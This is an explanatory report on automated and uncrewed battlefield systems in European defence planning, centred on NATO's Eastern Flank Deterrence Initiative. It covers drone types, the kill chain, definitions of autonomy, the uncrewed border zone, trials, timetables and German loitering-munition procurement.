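# Automated battlefield systems in European defence planning and the limits of drone and sensor autonomy

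## Automated weapons and Europe's defence problem

Automated battlefield systems are the sensors, drones, ground robots and software that take over part of the work of finding and attacking an enemy. Simple ones, such as land mines that explode with nobody watching them, are old. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made drones an everyday weapon. European members of NATO, an alliance of 32 North American and European states, now plan to line their eastern border with sensors and uncrewed vehicles. Under one such plan, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) of NATO's land command and the US Army in Europe, machines would meet an attacker before soldiers did. How well that could work depends partly on how much the machines can do without a person and partly on the kind of attack they face.

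### The machines

The most common weapon is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap aircraft with an explosive charge. Its pilot watches video from its camera through goggles and flies it into a vehicle or a soldier. By 2025 Ukrainian firms were making 4.5 million a year, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre. Any drone that destroys itself on its target is a one-way attack drone, though the term usually refers to larger types with a longer range. A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that can wait in the air until a target appears. Bomber drones drop their load and return, reconnaissance drones only watch, and interceptor drones bring down other drones. Ground robots are uncrewed vehicles that carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, clear mines or fire a machine gun. Soldiers use "effector" for anything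 that acts on a target, from a missile to a jammer.

Electronic warfare is the jamming, deceiving or intercepting of an enemy's radio, navigation and radar signals. It has shaped drones more than any other countermeasure, because a pilot who loses the radio link usually loses the drone. Molloy describes two ways engineers have responded. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, so there is no radio link to jam. Others use terminal guidance, which is software that steers the drone through the last stretch of its flight after the pilot has picked a target.

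Molloy credits small drones with about 80 percent of the casualties Ukraine inflicts, 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment it damages or destroys, and 86 percent of its commanders' targeting data. But Ukraine has at times run short of artillery shells, and with more of them the drones' share would probably be lower. A European army should therefore be careful about treating the 80 percent as a measure of what drones would do for it.

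### The kill chain

Military planners use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Suppose thirty Russian tanks and troop carriers cross the Lithuanian border before dawn.

Machines do most of the work of finding targets. Microphones and infrared cameras near the border pick up engine noise and heat, software separates the signal from the background, and the alert sends a reconnaissance drone to look. Soldiers call this "tipping and cueing": one sensor's alert directs another sensor, or a weapon, to the right place. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, is the most detailed account of how far software has advanced in such tasks in Ukraine. It reports that AI replaces 99 percent of human labour in sifting sound and text for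 intelligence. The study relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have reason to be optimistic, so the figure is probably somewhat high.

Someone then has to establish what the vehicles are. Automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies objects in sensor images, can label each vehicle as a tank or a truck. It is harder to tell whether a tank is Russian or belongs to a Lithuanian unit falling back along the same road, and a person makes that judgement. Meanwhile the drone keeps following the column and sends data to a shared digital map, such as Ukraine's Delta, where commanders see the vehicles move.

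A human commander decides whether to fire, at which vehicles and with what weapons. CSIS found that in Ukraine such decisions stayed "squarely in the human domain". The strike itself can combine human control with automation. An artillery crew may fire on the coordinates, or a pilot may fly an FPV drone to the column, select a tank and let the terminal guidance finish the approach. Ukrainian manufacturers described to CSIS a combination in which small drones first hit the lesser targets and wear down the defences around the important ones, and artillery follows with heavier fire. Afterwards a drone films the result, and someone reviews the video to decide whether the tank needs a second hit.

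Automating some steps of an attack strengthens the case for automating the rest. When finding an enemy column took hours, a commander's two minutes of thought added little delay. If sensors, software and drones need only seconds for their part, the commander's decision becomes the slowest step.

### Remotely piloted, automated, autonomous

"Unmanned" tells a reader only that nobody sits inside the machine. A person may still be flying it. A remotely piloted drone has somebody steering it over a radio link or a cable the whole way. An automated system carries out preset steps, like a drone that follows a list of coordinates and turns for home when its battery runs low. An autonomous system chooses for itself how to reach a goal, in conditions that nobody scripted. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon more narrowly, as one that can select and engage targets without further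 human action once somebody has activated it. (How closely a person should supervise such a weapon is a legal question as well as a technical one.)

These words describe individual functions better than whole machines. For example, an FPV drone with terminal guidance is remotely piloted for most of its flight and steers itself for the last few seconds, but it never selects its own target.

The terms used for automated weapons are easily confused. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, drones struck from above, and the surviving robots drove back behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, though people steered the robots remotely.

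CSIS concluded in 2025 that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", chiefly because the AI was not good enough. It also found that Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy and that Ukrainians often say "autonomous" when they mean "unmanned". The field moves quickly, and Molloy, whose evidence runs to June 2026, describes a steady push towards more AI in individual functions (guidance, targeting and navigation). When an official or a company announces an autonomous weapon, a useful question is which steps of the kill chain the weapon performs alone.

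### The attack that planners fear

Lt. Col. Sam Rosenberg, the US Army officer who led the development of EFDI, described the problem behind it to Octavian Manea in *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (2026). Russia can mass troops far faster than NATO can. In 2022 it assembled some 150,000 to 190,000 soldiers around Ukraine under cover of exercises. NATO keeps limited forces near the border, and some units that planners had counted on may not be there in future. Russia also has three clusters of anti-access/area-denial systems on the eastern flank, which are weapons that would hinder reinforcements on their way to the front.

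Rosenberg expects Russia to use these advantages to seize a piece of territory before the allies can agree on a response, and then "hide behind nuclear coercion to freeze the result". NATO would have to choose between accepting the loss and attacking a nuclear power to reverse it. Rosenberg sees the same plan for a fait accompli in Georgia in 2008, in Crimea in 2014 and in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. It worked in Crimea, which fell almost without a fight, but in 2022 Russia failed to take Kyiv and ended up in a long war of attrition, which Rosenberg regards as its fallback.

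He therefore wants NATO to plan against a fast opening attack rather than the way Russia fights in Ukraine today. That is reasonable, but it makes the plans hard to judge, because nearly all the evidence about drones since 2023 comes from a slow war along a settled front, where operators know the ground and have had years to adapt. A force that wears down infantry over months has not yet shown that it can halt an armoured brigade in the first two days of an attack.

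### The war in December 2026

The war in Ukraine is in its fifth year and close to deadlock. CIA director John Ratcliffe called it "virtually a strategic stalemate", as Culverwell reported in *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails* (2026). Russia has seized 19 percent of Ukraine since 2014, but in November it gained less than 20 square kilometres, compared with hundreds a month in 2024 and 2025, according to an AFP analysis in ta3's *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff put Russian losses in November at a record 68,104 killed or seriously wounded, a count Al Jazeera could not verify (*Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine*, republished in the Dominican Republic Post, 2026). Russian missiles and drones are hitting power plants, bridges and city centres. There is no ceasefire. Kyiv has offered to stop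 along the present front line, but Moscow still demands the parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions that it has failed to capture.

Armoured columns like the one in the example above now play a small part. To save manpower, Russian commanders replaced mechanised attacks with infiltration through gaps in the Ukrainian line. Konstantin Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel quoted in the Al Jazeera article, thinks this method is failing too, because Ukrainian forces have become better at finding infiltrators and Russia has fewer men to send. The improved detection is encouraging for planners who rely on sensors and drones, but the shortage of men would not hold in the opening days of a new war, when Russia would presumably attack with rested units at full strength.

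### When Russia could be ready

Rosenberg believes that Russia could threaten NATO's eastern flank with a large, fast attack about two years after the fighting in Ukraine ends. His estimate concerns Russia's capability, not its intentions, and he is an officer whose own concept is meant to meet that threat. Danish military intelligence independently reached a similar figure. Ukrainska Pravda's *Danish intelligence* (2025) reports its estimate that, after the fighting stops, Russia would need about six months to be able to fight a local war against one neighbour, two years for a regional war around the Baltic Sea, and five years for a large-scale war in Europe without US involvement. The Danes assumed that NATO would not rearm at the same pace as Russia.

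Lithuania's two intelligence services, AOTD and VSD, expect the course of the war in Ukraine to affect how soon Russia could be ready for another conflict. Their *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) draws on information up to February 2026. If a temporary ceasefire stops the fighting, they expect Russia to be ready for a limited conflict in the Baltic region in three to five years, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuanian intelligence warns Russia could target Baltic region within years* (2026). If the war continues, they expect this to take six to ten years. In their worst case, a peace agreement lifts most or all sanctions, and Russia could be ready for a limited conflict within one to two years and a large-scale one with NATO within six to ten, as LRT (2026), Lithuania's public broadcaster, reported.

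The difference between two years and five matters a great deal to a defence ministry that has yet to buy, test and connect its machines. Rosenberg's figure is near the Lithuanians' worst case, which is a sensible starting point for a military planner. But it is at the early end of the range, and the period does not begin until the fighting ends.

A small attack could come sooner, since it would need few troops. US intelligence agencies believe Vladimir Putin could try a limited attack on an ally within the next few years to test NATO's resolve, according to CP24's *U.S. intel assesses Putin could launch attack aimed at testing NATO unity* (2026). The Intellectualist's *U.S. Intelligence Sees Risk Putin Could Test NATO* (2026), which summarises American press reports, lists the scenarios analysts considered: cyberattacks, unmarked armed groups occupying territory, and a small land incursion.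 The analysts thought a ground attack improbable. In late August a senior EU official said European agencies saw no sign of a planned attack, according to The Straits Times' *No signs Russia prepping military attack on NATO countries* (2026). The two views are compatible, because a government can be willing to take a risk without having made preparations that a spy would notice. A dozen armed men without insignia in a border town would be harder for a sensor network to identify than thirty tanks, because software can classify a tank by its shape but has much less information for classifying a man in plain clothes.

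### Denial, punishment and the shortage of soldiers

The two classic ways to discourage an attack are deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, and deterrence by denial, which makes the attack likely to fail. Before 2022, Rosenberg told Manea, NATO relied heavily on punishment, and Ukraine's attempts to retake land have since shown how hard it is to reverse a seizure.

Deterrence by punishment is vulnerable to a fait accompli. Once Russian troops hold a town and Moscow has issued a nuclear threat, NATO's 32 governments must decide whether to start a bloody counter-offensive, and a Russian leader might bet that they will not. Under deterrence by denial, the defenders are already fighting when Russian troops cross the border, so less depends on what governments decide a week later.

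Denial deters only if the attacker believes the defence will work, however well it might actually fight. A Russian planner can count tanks in Lithuania from satellite photographs, but it is much harder to judge from outside how well a network of drones and software would perform under heavy jamming. Perhaps for that reason, EFDI does not rely on denial alone. Rosenberg places its "true deterrent value" in the ability to manoeuvre and to threaten something that Russia values, which is close to punishment.

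Stopping an attack at the border has traditionally taken many soldiers in the right place, and NATO does not have them there, which is the main reason machines are attractive. "We can replace drones, we can replace sensors," Rosenberg said, but a soldier is very hard to replace, and he doubts that Western societies could bear losses like Russia's, which he put at more than 1,000 soldiers a day. Ukrainian officials, who are under greater pressure, told CSIS that their central aim was to take soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has so many more. Software also shortens training. CSIS found that a soldier can learn to operate a drone's self-steering functions in half an hour to a day.

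Uncrewed forces still need many people. Molloy recounts that Ukraine has had to form drone companies within its brigades, create new military specialities for operators and support staff, and set up a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems. Remote control saves lives by moving soldiers away from the most dangerous ground, but every FPV drone in the air still needs a pilot. To defend a long border with fewer people, an army would need machines that perform more of the kill chain alone, and in 2025 CSIS found none that could perform all of it.

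## NATO's plan for an uncrewed zone on its eastern border

No single machine can yet carry out the whole kill chain, so EFDI would divide it among thousands of sensors, drones and robots, most of them in front of NATO's soldiers. The first part of the concept is an attack on Russia's three anti-access complexes, in which sensors would find the weapons and long-range one-way attack drones would arrive in such numbers that the defences could not stop them all. The second is the uncrewed zone, a belt along the border where machines would meet an invading army before soldiers did.

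Officials often call this belt the "autonomous zone", which is misleading because it would be uncrewed but only partly automated. Brigadier General Thomas Löwin, deputy chief of staff for operations at NATO's land command, described remotely operated and partly automated machines, with people making every decision to use force, according to the dpa report *NATO to boost eastern flank stockpiles, deploy robotic defences* (MIA, 2026).

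### The three layers

Rosenberg told Manea that the zone would have three layers, for detection, disruption and destruction. Sawser, a colonel on the US Army's engineer staff in Europe, describes the tasks of each layer in more detail in a set of slides, *Engineering and Constructing NATO's Technology-Forward Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (2026).

The detection layer consists of microphones and vibration detectors on the ground, tethered drones, scouting robots and long-range reconnaissance aircraft. Commanders would use these sensors to confirm that an attack was under way and to work out where its main effort lay. The thirty vehicles that crossed into Lithuania in the earlier example might be a diversion, and a defender who used most of the drones on them would have few left for the real attack. The sensors would also track each target they found, giving the next layer a current list of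 targets with their positions and likely routes.

In the disruption layer, cheap weapons start to hit the attacker. They include one-way attack drones, bomber drones and "launched effects", the US Army's name for small uncrewed aircraft that soldiers launch from the ground or from other aircraft to scout, jam or strike. Sawser first lists targets that help an army see and coordinate, such as reconnaissance units, command posts, jammers and drones, then artillery and missile launchers. The weapons would also delay the leading vehicles and the reserves behind them. Other machines on the slides would lay mines, string wire and dig anti-tank ditches. This layer can succeed without destroying many tanks if the force that reaches the next layer is slower, partly blind and less able to defend itself.

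The destruction layer uses heavy weapons. Rosenberg listed traditional long-range precision fires, along with cheaper long-range drones and munitions that crews fire from containers. These would pin down the enemy's leading units, destroy its main body and defeat its reserves, and soldiers would then counterattack. The sequence saves NATO's limited supply of expensive missiles for targets that drones have already exposed or weakened.

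A planned data backbone would connect the layers and pass sensor and targeting data between national systems, so that one country could detect an attacker and another could fire on it. Major General Christopher Norrie of the US Army described the aim as "one kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank" (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*).

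Rosenberg sees EFDI as a new version of Air-Land Battle, the US Army's Cold War doctrine for striking the second and third waves of a Soviet attack before they reached the front. The new elements are constant surveillance, large numbers of cheap weapons and software that helps commanders decide.

### What the zone would have to do to the numbers

Planners compare two armies by their "correlation of forces and means", a ratio of troops and weapons. The uncrewed zone is meant to change that ratio before NATO's soldiers fight. Sawser's diagram shows the ratios 1-9, 1-1 and 3-1. These probably mean that Russia begins with nine times NATO's strength in the sector, that the machines bring the two sides level, and that NATO has a three-to-one advantage by the time its soldiers advance. Three to one is the traditional rule of thumb for a successful attack, which fits the stated aim of saving soldiers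 for a counter-offensive.

If NATO's strength stays at 1 while Russia's starts at 9, the machines would have to remove 89 percent of the Russian force to reach parity. To give NATO a three-to-one advantage, they would have to remove 96 percent, leaving Russia with a third of one unit. An attacker would almost certainly stop or change its plan long before losses reached either level.

Russian losses cannot plausibly account for the whole change in the force ratio, so reinforcement would have to provide some of it. If NATO tripled its force in the sector while the machines fought, Russia would have to lose two thirds of its force for the sides to reach parity. Delay would also help, because a reserve brigade stuck behind a minefield does not count in the local ratio. The zone might therefore be worth having even if it destroyed far fewer vehicles than the diagram suggests, as long as it delayed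 Russian forces long enough for reinforcements to arrive. Sawser gave no calculation for the ratios in the slides, so they are best read as a goal.

The depth of the zone is also unsettled. Sawser drew belts of about 30 kilometres. In Ukraine the "kill zone", where drones and artillery quickly find and hit anything that moves, reaches 15 kilometres or more from the front line in some areas, according to C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military technology. Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's land command told the publication that experiments were still under way to find the effective size, which varies with the terrain. A 30-kilometre belt in north-eastern Estonia would include the city of Narva, on the Russian border, where no commander could treat everything that moves as a target until the residents had left.

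### From a wargame to a NATO concept

General Christopher Donahue took over the US Army's command in Europe in December 2024 and concluded that NATO had largely lost its ability to deter an attack on land. In April 2025, US European Command ran a wargame with all the services that simulated a Russian invasion. Rosenberg's team first worked on the plan for destroying the anti-access complexes. Around May, Donahue asked the planners to combine it with a way of creating more fighting capacity along the whole border, and they added the uncrewed zone. The wargame therefore gave the planners the problem to solve, but it did not test the zone, which they had not yet designed.

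Donahue announced the concept, called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line, in July 2025 at the LandEuro conference in Wiesbaden, Germany. According to Army Times (2025), his speech covered common launchers, standardised data systems and cloud-based coordination. By October, as drones repeatedly entered allied airspace, much of the practical work was on shooting them down. American soldiers were training Polish and Romanian troops to use an interceptor drone, and Danish troops were next. Brigadier General Curtis King, who commanded the US Army's air defence units in Europe, expected each country to have a similar capability by the end of the year.

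Löwin described the concept for a general audience in a January 2026 interview with the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*. *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus* (Bondarieva and Tyshchenko, 2026) reports that NATO wanted to put it into effect by the end of 2027 "if possible". Löwin also promised much larger stocks of weapons and ammunition in the frontline states. News agencies differed on what he meant by the "hot zone". In dpa's report it is the robotic belt on the border itself, while in AFP's report, carried by SpaceWar, it is an area behind the automated belt where traditional combat could take place.

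By spring 2026 officials were replacing "Line" with "Initiative" in the plan's name. In May, Donahue, Gent and other officers briefed reporters and officials at Crystal Arrow, an exercise in Latvia. Donahue said the work had moved beyond slides to fielding equipment and proving it in exercises. "We're not talking about science fiction," Gent said, citing press reports that Ukraine had captured a position in April with uncrewed systems alone. That is a good reason to take ground robots seriously, but capturing one position is a much smaller task than stopping an invasion.

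The latest target dates from the LandEuro conference in December 2026, where Brigadier General François d'Eimar de Jabrun of NATO's land command said that the command was aiming for an initial counter-drone capability in 2027 and that developers had completed a milestone for the common platform (Teige, 2026, *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*). The summary in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026) also refers to an "initial operational capability", the military term for a first usable version of a system.

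NATO plans to start with eight countries: Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria, according to Lenta.ru's *НАТО запланировало развернуть «автономную зону» на границах России к 2027 году* (2026), a Russian report based on Defense News. In the longer term, NATO hopes to adapt the system for all 32 members. The headline's claim that NATO plans to deploy the "autonomous zone" by 2027 goes further than the counter-drone target that de Jabrun announced.

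The choice of countries suits a drone defence better than a barrier against tanks. In 2025 senior leaders described the line as any European land border between NATO allies and Russia, according to NTSA, a US association for the training and simulation industry. The eight countries include Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria, which have no such border, but not Norway, which has one. Drones can reach those three countries, whereas a Russian armoured brigade would first have to cross Ukraine or the Black Sea.

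### Fifty capabilities and five priorities

EFDI depends on 50 capabilities, according to a description that the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group that campaigns for missile defence, has published. A capability here can be a type of weapon, a network or a way of supplying troops. The planners want each one to be affordable, able to work with allied equipment, easy to produce in quantity and easy to adapt. They put five groups first:

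- A command network that uses AI to help with decisions and logistics and that keeps working under attack. This group also includes protection, power generation and 3D printing of parts.
- A permanent network of sensors to detect, track and target enemy formations.
- Uncrewed weapons for direct fire, at targets the weapon's sensors can see, and for indirect fire, like artillery.
- Launched effects for use against massed armour.
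- Cheap precision munitions, including non-explosive ones, built with commercial technology.

The first two groups serve the detection layer and the links between layers, and the other three provide most of the means of attack. The list helps governments choose what to buy, which is partly why Rosenberg calls EFDI "a vehicle for burden-sharing". But it does not specify how many of each item the border needs, so a few prototypes of each of the fifty capabilities would satisfy it without being enough to stop an attack.

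### What Task Force X has tried

NATO tests equipment for EFDI through Task Force X, a series of trials in which companies bring their products to soldiers in the field. The products that perform best are supposed to go on to procurement. At the first trial, in Lithuania in September 2025, German troops used ground robots and counter-drone systems as part of their operations.

The second, in Finland that December, concentrated on connectivity. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Forging Strength through Unity* (2025), participants worked on links that survive interference, AI support for decisions, mobile and satellite networks, and continuing missions in extreme conditions. NATO called the event a technical demonstration and said the participants were working towards readiness for formal testing and evaluation. Its account is enthusiastic but gives no figures for how often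 links failed or how much jamming they withstood, so it is evidence of little more than the companies' ability to show working equipment.

Latvia's Mechanised Infantry Brigade used ground robots in operational testing during Crystal Arrow, an exercise held in the country in May 2026. Major Eduards Šinkūns, the brigade's head of operations and training, described a layered system of drones supported by infantry and artillery, and said troops trained daily to secure the kill zone with uncrewed systems alone. Gent acknowledged that it was not yet known how many machines each side would have, how well they would work or how effective the countermeasures would be. He thought exercises were the only way to find out. Exercises can show whether soldiers and machines work together, but they are a weaker test of how the machines would perform against an enemy free to jam and destroy them.

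Two other series of exercises contributed to the plan. In March 2026, American and Estonian troops connected experimental counter-drone sensors and weapons to a commercial cloud, according to DVIDS's *U.S. and Estonian Forces Strengthen Eastern Flank Defense During Digital Shield 2026* (2026). This carried air surveillance data to command systems quickly and securely under realistic conditions, according to the U.S. Army's *Army secretary highlights UAS marketplace, acquisition reform at Eurosatory 2026* (2026). The army planned Sword 26 for April and May in the High North, the Baltic region and Poland to put EFDI into practice on a larger scale, according to U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *US Army Europe and Africa leads NATO integration and readiness efforts* (2026). Latvia also hosted trials in October to test whether equipment from different suppliers could work together to detect and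 respond to drones.

### What is in place in December 2026

The clearest example of deployed equipment is MEROPS, an American system that launches interceptor drones. Rosenberg said several of the systems had gone to countries including Poland and Romania after the drone and balloon incursions of autumn 2025. Poland is building bunkers and deploying counter-drone systems under a national programme called East Shield, and the Baltic states are installing obstacles and sensors along their own defence line. The US Army's V Corps, which the army calls its only forward-deployed corps, already uses Maven, an American data platform with AI tools.

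Ground robots and shared air-defence data have reached trials. The machines that would lay mines and dig ditches were less advanced in March 2026. Sawser presented them then as requirements for industry to meet, and competitions, testing and production were still to come. The complete zone exists only as a plan, in which linked sensors along the border would direct drones, obstacles and long-range weapons across national boundaries.

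Some of the fielded items would exist without EFDI, since Poland and the Baltic states were strengthening their borders anyway. EFDI is supposed to contribute the connection between these items, which is still in development.

### What would stay the same

EFDI is a collection of equipment, networks and tactics for carrying out NATO's existing regional plans, which Rosenberg called "the law of the land" for defending each part of the alliance. It is not a plan, a single unit, a geographic line or a set of fixed positions, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's text. The planners have tried hard to correct the idea that it is a robotic wall. Löwin similarly described EFDI as a way of optimising existing defence plans, and thought it could also protect civilian sites such as airports, according to UNN, a Ukrainian news agency.

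NATO's forward troops would stay as well. NATO says it has nine battlegroups on its eastern flank, all within its command structure. Löwin said that troop numbers would not fall, because uncrewed systems could not deter or stop an enemy over the long term by themselves. Rosenberg's reason was that no uncrewed ground system is yet particularly good at manoeuvring and taking ground. The machines are meant to wear the attacker down so that soldiers can do those jobs with fewer losses.

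EFDI also has an offensive purpose. Russia could build a similar belt of sensors and drones, which NATO troops would have to break through to recover lost territory. The planners therefore want to use the zone to test ways of attacking such defences. They would also like the option of extending it eastwards before a crisis.

Brigadier General Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, treats the zone as one part of a larger defence. Drones and sensors would give Russia what he called a "day zero problem". Anti-tank ditches and other obstacles would slow its troops, and rocket artillery with a range of 290 kilometres would strike targets farther back. This combination is more convincing than drones alone, because an attacker who jammed the drones would still have to cross the ditches under fire.

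### How much depends on the United States

Rosenberg does not expect Americans to do most of the fighting in the uncrewed zone. Most of the units there would come from Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Germany, the Netherlands and other frontline nations. But he said NATO's way of war still depends heavily on American support, including airlift, satellites, intelligence, surveillance, command and control, air and missile defence, and long-range fires.

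That dependence varies across the three layers. European armies can buy or build most of what the disruption layer needs, such as small attack drones, mines and ground robots. Detection far behind the Russian border relies more on American satellites and aircraft, and destruction more on American missiles. The US Army's own description of its part, in *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (Blanco, 2026), features HIMARS rocket launchers, Apache helicopters and Maven. Without this support, a zone could still slow an attack near the border, but it would have more difficulty finding and destroying the reserves behind the attack, and the plan in Sawser's diagram depends on defeating both the first and the second wave.

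On 30 June 2026, in the Estonian border town of Valga, Donahue pledged that the United States would stand with its allies in defending the Baltic states, according to The Straits Times' *US will stand with European allies in defence of Baltics* (2026). NATO assigned a second multinational corps headquarters to the region the same day. Frontline governments are nevertheless preparing to fight the first days of a war largely by themselves, according to a Politico report summarised in РБК-Україна's *Країни східного флангу НАТО зміцнюють оборону під новий сценарій* (2026).

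Their caution seems sensible even if every American promise is sincere. When US forces in the Middle East needed protection from drones during Operation Epic Fury, the army sent MEROPS there within days. Rosenberg rightly described this as a success for an idea his command had developed in Europe, but it also shows how quickly another war can create demand for the same equipment.

### Doubts about the concept and its timetable

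Most of the detailed public accounts of EFDI come from the officers building it or from reporters at military events. C4ISRNET disclosed that NATO paid for journalists' travel and accommodation at Crystal Arrow. The most useful outside evidence is CSIS's research on Ukraine, which supports a modest version of the zone. If people on NATO's border still have to decide whether to fire, as they did in Ukraine in 2025, the zone would need many trained operators behind it, and radio links or cables that survive the first hours of an attack.

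Rosenberg thinks the main difficulty is industrial. NATO's members cannot yet produce enough of the machines at an affordable price or replace them quickly enough. Sawser's diagram assigns 2,649 targets, from tanks to command posts, in one division-level battle. If drones had to hit all of them and each target took three, a figure chosen only for illustration, the defenders would use about 8,000. Ukraine's manufacturers made more FPV drones than that on an average day in 2025, so a wartime industry could produce that many. But European armies would need the drones in storage before the war started, and stored drones can quickly become obsolete.

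Rosenberg also named technical gaps, including resistance to electronic warfare and ways of defeating Russia's counter-drone weapons, and called them solvable. That may be overconfident, because an opponent who uses jamming studies each solution and changes methods. NATO would need to keep updating its machines for as long as the zone existed, but Rosenberg said that military procurement often takes decades.

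Political differences may be harder to resolve. Gent said that NATO's members differ in how far they allow autonomous sensors to trigger weapons. The argument for deterrence by denial was that the defenders would already be fighting while governments deliberated. But if a sensor in Latvia finds a target for a launcher in Lithuania, and the two governments have not agreed in advance who may approve the shot, the defenders have to wait for a decision, which is the delay Russia hopes to exploit.

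The timetable has slipped, and the work due by the end of 2027 has narrowed. King forecast that each country would have a counter-drone capability by the end of 2025, but the target for the first shared one is 2027, although King may have meant separate national systems. In January 2026, Löwin hoped to have the whole concept in effect by the end of 2027, but the December 2027 target covers only drone defence. De Jabrun's reported remarks include no deployment dates for individual sites in Latvia.

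NATO may still have enough time, because Rosenberg's estimate of two years begins when the fighting in Ukraine ends. Even a ceasefire this month would put the danger in late 2028. By then the eight countries could plausibly have interceptors, sensors and obstacles along much of the border, with some shared data. A zone that could destroy most of an invading force before soldiers fought would need far larger stocks of weapons and agreed rules for firing across borders, and neither has a firm public date.

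## What European governments are buying and how it has tested

NATO buys little equipment itself, so most of the drones for EFDI's uncrewed zone would have to come from national orders. A parliament may approve money long before soldiers have a weapon they can use, so the size of an order can be misleading. Germany's purchase of loitering munitions is the best documented example. As of December 2026, German soldiers have begun to train with them, but the government cannot yet order them in bulk.

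### Germany's loitering munitions

On 25 February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, approved a €268 million contract with each of two young companies, Helsing for its HX-2 drone and Stark for its Virtus (Defense News, 2026). The contracts cover 4,300 HX-2 and 2,200 Virtus, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. That is about €62,000 per HX-2 and €122,000 per Virtus. The drones themselves must cost less because, according to Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €540M Medium-Range Loitering Munition Procurement from Helsing and Stark Defence*, the contracts also include training equipment, accessories and documentation.

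These weapons are larger and fly much farther than the FPV drones that Ukraine makes by the million. Virtus has a range of over 130 kilometres and can fly for up to 90 minutes, according to STARK (2026). Wiegold (2026) reported in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr* that the defence ministry wants loitering munitions for precise strikes beyond the range of artillery. An operator decides whether the drone attacks.

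Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, is the third supplier. It signed its contract in April 2026, with a first order of €300 million and deliveries starting in the first half of 2027, according to Janes. The company started late, and according to DroneXL (2026), Bloomberg's sources said in January that it had failed to present a working demonstrator, while the HX-2 and Virtus had done well in tests. The ministry hired three makers partly in case one of them never reached series production, according to Defense Mirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*. It also wanted weapons with different strengths.

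The parliamentary committee capped purchases at €1 billion per manufacturer and required a new vote before each further release of money. The ministry's original plan would have let Helsing's contract grow to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion, DroneXL (2026) reported. The government can also cancel a contract if the weapon fails qualification, the tests that must show it is safe and effective.

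Germany's firm orders in November 2026 covered only the munitions needed for qualification tests, because the Bundestag allows a series purchase only after a weapon has passed, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The 6,500 drones approved in February are therefore not yet in stock, though the ministry may buy them later.

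The procurement office expected the first deliveries for training before the end of the year. Panzerbrigade 45, the German armoured brigade in Lithuania, would be the first large unit to receive the weapons, from 2027, according to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). In November the brigade trained with loitering munitions in Lithuania for the first time, in an exercise with two opposing sides, according to the Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026). In Denmark, the reconnaissance regiment in Varde has become the first unit to complete operator training on Virtus, hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026) reports.

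### Plans in Britain, France and the border states

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed an army mix of about 20 percent crewed vehicles and aircraft, 40 percent reusable uncrewed systems, and 40 percent expendables such as shells, missiles and one-way attack drones. It also proposed a Digital Targeting Web to link sensors and weapons. The percentages don't set quantities, so an army could reach them by buying thousands of drones or by scrapping tanks, and scrapping tanks would leave it weaker.

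France has focused on building the organisation first. Its defence ministry created an agency for military AI, AMIAD, in 2024. The agency and the army then began Pendragon, a project that aims to form a combat unit of ground robots and drones by 2027. One experimental unit could teach the army a lot about command, maintenance and training, but it would cover only a few kilometres of front.

The states on the border have put much of their effort into older technology. Poland launched East Shield in 2024 with a budget of 10 billion złoty, about €2.3 billion, for fortifications, obstacles and surveillance along its borders with Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. The Baltic states agreed on their common defence line the same year, and Estonia planned 600 bunkers for its section. This is a sensible way to spend early money, because a ditch dug in 2025 will still stop a vehicle in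 2030, when a drone of the same age may be useless.

### What the EU pays for

The EU's Defence Readiness Roadmap 2030, which the European Commission published in October 2025, set dates for joint projects. The European Drone Defence Initiative is due to be working by the end of 2027, and Eastern Flank Watch, which would strengthen surveillance and defences along the EU's eastern border, by the end of 2028. Thirteen member states, Norway and Ukraine are taking part in Eastern Flank Watch, according to HNonline.sk's *Protidronová iniciatíva aj stráženie východného krídla. Eurokomisia navrhuje päť nových obranných projektov* (2026).

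EU governments approved five joint projects, including one for the eastern border, only in September 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security*, 2026). Approval made the projects eligible for money from the European Defence Industry Programme, which supports industrial cooperation. That left just over two years to turn the border project into a working defence.

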